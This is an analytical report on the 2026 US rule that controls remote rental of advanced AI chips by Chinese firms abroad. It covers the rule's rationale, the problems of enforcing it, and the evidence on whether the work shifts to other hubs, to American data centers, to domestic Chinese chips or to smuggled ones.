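Supporters of the rule argue that it makes little sense to stop a Chinese company from importing a chip but let it use the same chip in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to align controls on remote access with those on physical shipments. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, made the same case in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China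 Was Exploiting* (2026), and added that America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

Critics can point out that Washington began allowing some sales of good chips to China ten months before the rule. Under BIS's January policy, a Shanghai developer can apply to import H200s and expect a case-by-case review. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that this policy creates ambiguity and enforcement problems, and gives China more high-end chips to develop better models. The institute also calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for restricted companies, so it objects to selling the H200, not to controlling rentals.

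Moolenaar's statement is still literally true, since the H200 was not Nvidia's best chip in 2026. But the rule does not treat rentals exactly like shipments. A Chinese company that wants to import B200s can expect a refusal, while an operator that wants to rent them to the same company gets a case-by-case review. Below 12 million TPP, the tenant does not trigger a license requirement. The rule makes US policy much more consistent, but how closely the treatment of rentals matches that of shipments depends on which licenses BIS approves.

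### Sales today and competitors tomorrow

Tan has noted that rentals kept Chinese customers using American technology even when they could not import it. The rule puts that business at risk, and the Institute for Security and Technology says such restrictions trade commercial competitiveness, among other things, against national security. Nvidia could lose a lot of business in the region, even if its sales billed to Singapore overstate how much.

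In the short run Nvidia may lose less than this suggests, because it can sell the same chips in other countries if buyers there are waiting for them. American companies can also keep filling data centers in Johor. The data-center expert Chen Jingwei, quoted by Yicai Global, expects local operators to look for customers beyond China. Finding enough of them could be difficult. An AI chip industry insider told the same outlet that Southeast Asia could not use all the AI output its data centers would produce if they stopped serving China.

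The rule may also speed up the development of Chinese chips. An industry insider told Yicai Global that Chinese companies will keep building computing centers with domestic servers in 2027, even if that means slower progress and lower returns, because no big internet company dares to fall behind. Chen thinks Southeast Asian operators may also turn to Chinese chips once these mature. Nvidia would then have lost customers in Malaysia as well as in China.

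This is probably the most serious commercial objection, but Beijing was already pushing its companies toward domestic chips before the rule, so the rule would not be the only cause of the shift. The supply of domestic chips is also limited. In Zakaria's central estimates, they had less total computing power than the chips China rented abroad, so China would have to more than double its domestic stock to replace everything it rents. If that takes several years, the rule will slow Chinese developers for that long, which is what BIS wants. But if the extra demand makes Chinese chip makers grow faster, the United States will have gained only a temporary advantage and will face a stronger competitor.

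### Bargaining with Beijing

Before the rule, the United States could threaten to end the rentals if China did something it disliked. Tan thought this might be why the United States had left the gap open. Once the United States carries out the threat, it can no longer use it as leverage, and Chinese companies have a strong reason to arrange their business so that the same threat cannot work again.

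Washington can still offer concessions, however, because BIS can decide how many licenses to grant and can revise the rule after the comment period. The timing also made the rule a natural subject for negotiation. China's commerce ministry issued its warning days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). The ministry accused Washington of departing from what the two presidents had agreed.

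China's threat of retaliation should be taken seriously because Washington has given way before, when it suspended the 2025 extension of its blacklist as part of a truce with China. It could suspend the remote-access rule too. But countermeasures would also hurt China, and a government that hoped to bargain would likely issue a conditional warning just before a summit.

If companies expect Washington to trade the rule away in a deal, they may wait before canceling contracts or moving data, which would weaken the rule even if the trade never happens. Congress makes such a trade harder. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight, and a committee chairman who has just praised the rule for sending Beijing a message will not want it suspended.

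The rule may be more political because of who wrote it. BIS attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff. Stan quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS's licensing officers now have to work to a 90-day deadline while applying a complicated text drafted largely by people outside their agency.

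### What Washington can see

Tan also argues that rentals gave the United States a chance to learn what Chinese developers were doing. If these developers move to machines in China, American officials will find it harder to tell how much computing power they have or what they train with it.

How much Washington learned from data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia is not public. Operators generally did not look at their tenants' work, and some tenants used local companies to conceal their identities. BIS could learn more from license applications than it knew before, since each would link a named customer to a number of chips. Washington would lose more information if Chinese companies abandoned foreign data centers than if most of them stayed under licenses. This objection is therefore mainly an argument for granting licenses with reporting conditions, and a weaker argument against requiring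 licenses.

### Other countries' companies, American rules

China's commerce ministry says the United States has "arbitrarily interfered in the normal trade and cooperation" between Chinese companies and those of other countries. Beijing has an obvious interest in saying so, but a Malaysian business owner could make the same complaint, because a Malaysian company may now need Washington's permission to serve a Chinese customer from a building in Malaysia, even though Malaysian law allows it.

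The United States answers that it is regulating its own technology, and that nobody has to buy an Nvidia chip, but those who do accept the conditions attached. This argument is convincing for chips ordered after November 2026, but less so for chips that arrived in 2024, when BIS had published no such condition. It hardly justifies the threat to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, because that would punish exporters of furniture or rubber gloves for what a data center's tenants do.

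The rule also gives operators more work, because BIS expects data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership by people in restricted countries. When the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, Wise was already warning cloud companies to prepare for more customer verification and for paperwork on individual transactions.

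The threshold limits this burden. Reaching 12 million TPP takes about 300 Blackwell chips, which cost about $13 million at the price of INF's racks. An operator negotiating a contract on that scale already has lawyers and checks whether the customer can pay. It does not have to investigate every small customer, but it still has to watch them in case they grow or turn out to belong to the same parent company. Large American cloud companies can spread the cost of these checks over many customers, which gives them an advantage over local operators in addition to their exemption from destination licenses.

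### Catching a hidden tenant

A company could try to evade the rule by hiding its ownership. The developer in the hard-drive case rented through a company with three Malaysian directors. The new rule would cover that company because coverage depends on the ultimate parent, but the operator would have to find out who the parent was. Garcia Herrero, using industry data, could not identify the tenants of about 31% of the region's capacity.

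Intermediaries cause a similar problem. An operator can rent 1,000 B200s to a cloud company in Singapore, which rents them to someone else. The rule also covers indirect access, but the operator may have no right to see the cloud company's contracts, and the cloud company may not want to share them.

Whether a supplier breaks the rule also depends on what it knows. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from evidence that someone deliberately avoided finding out. Nvidia would risk breaking the rule if it shipped 5,000 chips to an unknown firm in Kuala Lumpur without asking who would use them. But a supplier that makes reasonable inquiries and receives convincing false answers may not have broken the rule, and BIS would then have to pursue the people who lied, who may be in China.

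BIS has few inspectors for a rule that covers data centers worldwide, and they generally need the host government's cooperation to visit one. A visit also reveals less about rentals than about smuggling, because an inspector can count the chips to check that none are missing but can't tell who is using them remotely. To find that out, BIS needs contracts, payment records and usage logs, which are easier to get from an American company than from a local one with no business in the United States.

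Large tenants are much easier to find. A cluster of 36,000 B200s needs a huge building, bank loans and a supplier willing to deliver more than a billion dollars of hardware. Too many people know about such a project for ByteDance to hide its role behind three local directors. The rule will probably work best against the biggest users of rented chips, who also have the most to gain from training on them, and worst against companies that need only a few hundred or a few thousand chips.

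## When enforcement tightens in one place, does the work move to another?

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly documented a Chinese company moving its work from one foreign hub to another because of US enforcement. Journalists had reported canceled leases, inquiries about new ones, and companies that rented in several countries at once. These reports don't show that work moved, because Chinese demand for computing power grew so fast in 2025 and 2026 that most hubs were gaining business anyway.

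### What would count as a move

One hub is a substitute for another if its use rises because the other has become more expensive, riskier or closed. If the United States makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips in Malaysia and a developer then signs a new contract, there could be several reasons for the contract.

| What happens | Example | Substitution? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing work moves | The developer stops a job in Johor and restarts it in Tokyo | Yes |
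| New work starts elsewhere | It keeps its Johor cluster but puts the next one in Tokyo | Only if it would otherwise have chosen Johor |
| Only the contracting company changes | A new subsidiary signs for the same servers in Johor | No |
| All hubs grow together | It rents more in Johor and in Tokyo, as it had planned to | No |

The developer in the hard-drive case changed only the contracting company when it replaced its Singapore subsidiary with a Malaysian one. New work is the hardest to classify, because whether the crackdown displaced it depends on what the company would have done otherwise.

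Economists who study mergers measure this kind of shift with the diversion ratio, the share of one seller's lost sales that its rivals gain. (The term is unrelated to the diversion of smuggled chips.) For data centers, it is the share of one hub's lost use that other hubs gain. In an invented example, a crackdown causes Chinese companies to use 100 fewer units of computing power in Malaysia and 60 more in other foreign hubs, so the ratio is 60 ÷ 100, or 0.6. The companies may have moved the other 40 units to data centers in China or given up that work.

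Growth in the market can hide a hub's losses. In a hypothetical case, Chinese use of Malaysian data centers was on course to grow from 500 units to 700 but reaches only 600, while use of other hubs was on course to grow from 200 to 300 and reaches 360. Relative to those paths, Malaysia has lost 100 units and its rivals have gained 60. Anyone who compared only the totals before and after would see growth everywhere and conclude that nothing had moved.

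Nobody publishes figures for Chinese use of each hub, so there is no way to calculate how much work moves to another hub when enforcement tightens. The best evidence comes from a few episodes in which access tightened or loosened and reporters described what companies did next.

### April 2025: the H20 and the rise in offshore training

In April 2025 the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for China. Seven months later the Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times reported that offshore training had increased steadily since April.

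This is the most direct report of work moving abroad because of a tighter rule, but it doesn't show work moving from one hub to another. The rule reduced the supply of chips inside China, so at most the companies replaced chips at home with chips abroad. The evidence for the increase is also thin, since it comes from two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter and the article gives no figures.

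The increase may also have other causes. The trade was already growing before April, since Aivres and Indosat had made their deal in mid-2024 and the engineers with the suitcases had flown to Malaysia in March. Blackwell chips were reaching foreign data centers during 2025, which gave developers a reason to train abroad regardless of what happened to the H20. In May the administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which could have made such deals harder.

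The H20 is also poor at training, so losing it would not directly force anyone to train elsewhere. But a company with fewer H20s for answering users' requests might use its better chips at home for that and send its training abroad. The limit did not last long. In July the administration said it would allow H20 sales again, and Beijing then discouraged companies from buying them. The limit probably contributed to the rise in offshore training, but there is no good way to tell how much.

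Some of the growth was in Europe. From May 2025 a foreign subsidiary of ByteDance rented 2,304 B200s in Glomfjord, a small town on a fjord in northern Norway, according to Huxiu. The site has hydropower and a cold climate, and the order brought the European cloud company that ran it about three-quarters of its revenue that year. (INF Tech rents exactly the same number of chips in Jakarta, probably by chance, since 32 racks of 72 chips and 288 servers of eight both come to 2,304.)

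The Norwegian lease began about a month after the H20 limit. A company can rent installed servers within a month, but a cluster of 2,304 new chips usually takes longer to negotiate and set up, so ByteDance had probably chosen Norway before April. In any case, it was renting there long before the United States restricted rentals in Southeast Asia.

### Tencent's chips in Japan

In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider, according to Tan. That is $80,000 per chip, nearly twice what Indosat paid per chip to buy its racks outright.

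Japan is a US ally, and an operator there could import the chips without a license. Tencent may have gone there because it found a provider that could deliver 15,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, which few could, rather than because Southeast Asia was becoming risky. Malaysia's permit rule had taken effect that July, and Nvidia had tightened its audits of customers. But the permits did not affect tenants, and no new US rule had made it harder to rent in Malaysia than in Japan.

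Tencent's next big deal makes it even less likely that the company was trying to leave Southeast Asia. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Tencent had signed a five-year lease for about 100,000 advanced chips in several Oracle data centers there, its largest overseas lease (recounted in Stan, 2026, *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports*). If Tencent had left the region to avoid risk, it would hardly have returned within a year for nearly seven times as many chips. Japan added to the chips Tencent could use in Southeast Asia rather than replacing them.

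### A test in reverse

If restrictions on chip sales to China push work abroad, lifting them should bring some of it back. In January 2026, BIS began considering licenses for H200s bound for China, but demand for chips abroad showed no sign of falling afterwards.

Early that year, Chinese developers were negotiating to rent Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia’s Rubin GPU in the cloud*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. They were doing so even though insiders described renting Blackwell chips as costly and awkward. Moonshot later signed a $150 million lease for a cluster of B300s in Indonesia, and Tencent signed with Oracle. The Institute for Progress, cited by Garcia Herrero, estimates that computing power rented abroad will grow from 23% of China's total in 2026 to as much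 as 32% in 2027.

This is a weak test, however, because the reopening was so limited. The H200 was two generations behind Rubin, and each shipment came with conditions on volume, testing and customers. Beijing's response to the offer was also lukewarm, according to Tan. Large, unrestricted sales of Blackwells to China, which nobody has tried, might well have reduced rentals abroad.

Companies also seem to have been short of every kind of chip. Stan reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent placed large orders for the Nvidia chips they were allowed to buy while also renting chips abroad. In such a shortage, a new source of chips at home adds to the total supply, and companies keep using the chips they rent.

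The shortage can also slow the move to other hubs when one closes. If the chips in Japan and Norway are already in use, a tenant forced out of Malaysia must outbid a current user or wait for new chips, so other hubs may gain little at first, even if tenants want to move there.

### The rush of November 2026

Pressure on rentals in Southeast Asia increased sharply in early November, two weeks before BIS issued its rule. On November 3 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their capacity. Huxiu adds that Nvidia's sales staff gave the instruction orally and that it applied to new contracts.

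The next day, the newspaper reported that Oracle had canceled Tencent's lease after US officials raised concerns about it. Officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had also visited the company and urged it to support Chinese-made chips. In a dispatch carried by Business Standard as *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026), Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report and that Oracle, Tencent and the White House had not responded to requests for comment.

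If the report is right, this is by far the largest documented loss of capacity for a Chinese tenant. Oracle had strong financial reasons to keep the contract, since Tencent was to pay about 30% of the $7 billion up front, or $2.1 billion, and Oracle was borrowing heavily to expand. That makes political pressure a more plausible explanation than Oracle changing its mind on its own. But both governments were pressing the two companies, and outsiders can't tell which government had more effect. No report has named a replacement for the 100,000 chips.

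Moonshot came closest to moving work to another hub. Tom's Hardware, citing CNBC, reported on November 5 in *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* that the company was in talks with at least one European data center about clusters of 8,000 or more chips. Moonshot mainly wanted them for inference but had also asked about training. Hess (2026) noted in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that American law did not yet stop cloud providers from selling computing power to Chinese companies.

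The talks had presumably started before the news about Nvidia's cap and Oracle's cancellation, and Moonshot had a simpler reason to look for chips wherever it could. When it released Kimi K3 in July, demand was so high that within three days the company had to stop accepting new members until it could add computing power. ByteDance was also planning to expand outside Asia and was looking for developers to extend its project at Pecém, a port in northeastern Brazil, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026). A week later BIS put Brazil on its list of countries that need a license for advanced chips.

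On November 12, Reuters cited three unnamed people who said Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad because they feared a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would lead Washington to restrict remote access (The Business Times, *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal*, 2026). A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to reserve capacity, and some companies had contacted data-center operators. Smaller AI developers were considering similar steps.

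The report names no signed contract, and some of the activity it describes was only discussion. It also says that the smaller developers considered approaching big providers in Southeast Asia, where a crackdown was most likely. They were trying to get access before enforcement tightened. If they had expected enforcement to be much weaker somewhere else, they would have had more reason to go there.

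American officials may have expected the trade to spread. The South Korean outlet iNews24, citing The Information, reported that a draft of the rule would have added seven countries to the license requirement. Two of them, Norway and South Africa, are not on the final list. The reports don't explain why the draft included Norway, but ByteDance's cluster in Glomfjord is an obvious possibility.

### Since the rule

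The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot canceled its Indonesian lease. The rule is the likely cause, since Moonshot canceled within days of it. At the price per chip in Tencent's leases in Japan and with Oracle, $150 million would rent about 2,000 chips, roughly six times the number of B200s an operator may provide without a license.

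Moonshot had not planned to use the cluster before 2027, when it reportedly intended to train K3's successor there, so no existing work had to leave Indonesia. Moonshot lost the capacity it had planned to use, and no report says where it will train the model now.

The other reports since November 19 also describe losses without matching gains. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that B300 rental prices were falling by November 25 and that Asian data centers were looking for American customers. The chief executive of Liquid Compute said the data centers were "trying to broker it into the US". Prices would fall if Chinese customers were leaving faster than others could replace them. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), also citing Bloomberg, counts four loans totaling $7.8 billion that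 face delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, though no one has reported a canceled loan.

These reports allow a crude version of the diversion calculation. Oracle's and Moonshot's canceled leases in Southeast Asia come to about 102,000 chips. The only large alternative whose size is known is the cluster of 8,000 or more chips that Moonshot discussed in Europe. The ratio is zero if only signed contracts count, and would be about 0.08 (8,000 ÷ 102,000) if Moonshot had signed for 8,000 chips and all of them replaced lost ones.

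The true figure could be higher, because companies have reason to keep new leases quiet. Operators that already served large Chinese tenants have until February 17 to get a license, so most of those tenants had no need to leave in the first two weeks. The lack of any known move to the Gulf or Central Asia in that time is therefore weak evidence about what will happen in 2027. Five days after the rule took effect, Garcia Herrero wrote that it was unclear how quickly Chinese companies would leave Southeast Asia and whether they could find a replacement. The rule may also have effects outside Southeast Asia, since deals in Japan were already under review and ByteDance's data centers in Finland could be covered.

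### Other reasons for a slowdown in Malaysia

The effect of the rule is hard to isolate in Malaysia's investment figures. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Xinhua gives 95.8 billion for the first half. If the two figures cover the same investments, the third quarter brought only 27.7 billion, compared with an average of 47.9 billion in each of the first two. Approvals for huge projects are naturally uneven, and a slowdown that began in the summer can't be the result of a rule issued in November.

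American policy could also reduce investment for reasons unrelated to Chinese tenants. In November President Trump announced a plan to restrict US companies from building data centers overseas, though its details were still undecided in early December. Analysts cited by Xinhua expect the proposed tax, together with the chip licenses, to slow construction in the region.

In September, Lee (2026) reported in *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* that Microsoft and Google were driving the next wave of AI capacity in Malaysia. If they keep expanding, Johor could have more capacity in use in 2028 than it does now, even after losing most of its Chinese tenants. Substitution should therefore be measured by how much computing power restricted users have in each place, not by total capacity.

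### What slows a move

Unlike the bitcoin miners of 2021, a company that rents chips in Malaysia has no machines to take with it. To move its work, it needs another operator that already has suitable chips.

Replacing the chips that China rents in Southeast Asia with chips in the Gulf or Central Asia would be difficult. Zakaria's central estimate is that China rents about a million H100-equivalents abroad, and Garcia Herrero reports that two-thirds of the demand is in Southeast Asia. That makes about 680,000 H100-equivalents, or some 270,000 B200s, which would need about 500 megawatts at the density of INF's racks. Four Gulf sites have announced first stages that also total 500 megawatts, but none was in regular operation in early December, and their owners were building them for other customers. Kazakhstan's first three large data centers would have a combined capacity of about 300 megawatts.

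Money alone can't get data centers built quickly. Kevin Guan, the chief investment officer of Bridge Data Centres, said there are "physical limits to how quickly you can build" at scale (Tsui, 2026, *Developers are rethinking data center design*). Even the fastest builders in Johor take 9 to 12 months to deliver a data center, according to Huxiu, and a grid connection there can take a year.

Leases of five to seven years also make tenants less likely to move. A tenant that has prepaid as much as Tencent agreed to would lose a lot by leaving, which should discourage it from moving for a slightly lower price. The prepayment is less of an obstacle when the law makes a lease unusable, though the two sides may then argue over who bears the loss. According to Faisal, banks have begun to demand clauses on export controls before they lend, so future contracts will probably deal with this more clearly.

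Cables matter less for training than for other work. Sending training data to a new site over a fast line takes days, while a company might wait months for chips. But Moonshot's talks in Europe were mainly about inference, and a service that answers users all day needs a reliable connection to them. Kazakhstan would be poorly suited to that kind of work because it has few cable routes abroad.

Operators in the Gulf and Kazakhstan also have a reason to turn away large Chinese tenants, because hosting them could put the operators' own chip licenses at risk.

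Since November 19, the biggest obstacle to moving the work has been the headquarters test, which now applies to tenants as well as buyers. If a Shanghai developer leaves Johor for Osaka, Riyadh or Glomfjord, the new operator needs the same license to serve it above the threshold as the old one did. Moving doesn't make it easier to hide the developer's identity either. Huxiu reports that if a data center can't or won't provide information about its customers, BIS treats that as a warning sign and may presume from it that the supplier knew about them. The fine for a violation can be twice the value of the transaction, according to another Huxiu article.

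Before the rule, a company might have moved to a country with looser controls. Now a move helps only if the new operator is more likely to get a license or has chips that operators in Malaysia can't get. Operators in allied countries such as Japan have a small advantage because they don't need a license to import the chips.

### The alternatives compared

The table compares the places where a Chinese developer could look in early December 2026 for a large cluster, meaning one above the rule's threshold.

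| Where | How soon | Scale | US license needed | Openness to Chinese tenants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hubs: Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand | Weeks, on installed chips | About two-thirds of China's rentals abroad | For the tenant, and for new chips unless the operator is American | High until November 2026 |
| Licensed hubs: the Gulf states | 2027 for most new sites | Up to 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain in the 2025 approvals | For the tenant and the chips | Low, with no known large tenant |
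| Candidate hubs: Central Asia | Mid-2027 at the earliest | About 900 chips | For the tenant and the chips | Untested |
| Allied countries: Japan, Norway | Weeks, on installed chips | Known leases of 15,000 and 2,304 chips | For the tenant | Proven before the rule |
| Data centers in the United States | Weeks, if chips are free | The world's largest supply | Apparently none | Legal, but politically risky |
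| Chinese chips in China | Depends on chip production | About 900,000 H100-equivalents | None for renting them | Full |
| Chinese chips abroad | Years, for large clusters | Very small | None for the tenant under the November rule | High |

The wait is weeks at best, as with the former bitcoin miner's servers in Brisbane. A tenant that needs new hardware may wait a year, as INF did. The figure for Chinese chips in China is Zakaria's central estimate from spring 2026, so the stock has probably grown since.

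### Renting in America

The United States is the one place with plenty of Nvidia's best chips where the rule appears not to apply. Gardizy reported in *China's Nvidia Loophole* that big Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance, had used or tried to use American data centers to get chips they could not import. Six months before the rule, Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to turn to American ones.

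If Tan is right, the rule could send work from neutral countries to the United States. No such move has come to light, and companies have good reasons to hesitate. American intelligence agencies can collect information more easily at home, and Congress may close this route as well. Oracle's cancellation is another reason. By the newspaper's account, a few conversations with US officials led Oracle to cancel a $7 billion lease in Southeast Asia before any rule prohibited it. Officials would find it even easier to persuade an American provider with Chinese tenants in Virginia.

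### Going home

Chinese companies could also bring the work back to China, where they would easily find buildings for it. ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026) reports that ByteDance uses about a fifth of the country's 24 gigawatts of data-center capacity, and that another 20 gigawatts are on the way. The 500 megawatts needed to replace the companies' Southeast Asian capacity would be a small addition.

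Replacing Nvidia chips with Chinese ones would be difficult. Two of China's best, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590, perform about 55% to 75% below an H100, according to Garcia Herrero. At that level of performance, replacing 680,000 H100-equivalents would take between 1.5 and 2.7 million Chinese chips, which would also use more power than the Nvidia chips they replaced. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes such chips, has limited capacity, and phone and car makers compete for it. The option of having Chinese designs made abroad has also narrowed. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) reports that TSMC and Samsung suspended supplies to China after the rule.

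A company that brings its work home can expect to get it done, but later or on a smaller scale, as DeepSeek's experience shows. In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, but repeatedly postponed the release because of unstable hardware, immature software and slow connections between chips. By April 2026 it had completed the later stages of training for a much larger model, V4-Pro, on about 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, but it still lacked enough good chips to serve the model to everyone who wanted it.

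Some companies had started shifting to Chinese chips before the rule. Feng (2026) reports in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* that in May 2026 ByteDance was giving Chinese chips a larger share of its growing budget, partly to reduce geopolitical risk and partly because Beijing wanted it to. Radar Digital reports that since the rule, Alibaba has been expanding the use of its own chips, while Tencent expects its Hunyuan model to be delayed. Tencent's expected delay is the best sign so far that some of the lost computing power is not being replaced anywhere, at least for now.

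Southeast Asian operators could in principle keep their tenants by installing Chinese chips, but Tan describes a severe shortage of Chinese chips available for export. A Chinese developer would also gain little by renting chips in Johor that it could use in Inner Mongolia.

### Going underground

The last option is illegal. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, November 10, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report on documents that show Moonshot agreeing to rent 32 B300 servers inside China, where the United States does not allow the chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. At eight chips per server, the deal would have covered about 256 chips, far too few to replace the Indonesian cluster.

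In 2025, pressure on smugglers pushed Chinese developers toward renting. Limits on renting could now push some of them back to smuggled chips, especially those that need only a few hundred chips and can't wait for Huawei's. Smuggled chips in China would not be a gain for any foreign hub, and they would be harder for American officials to find than a leased cluster in Johor.
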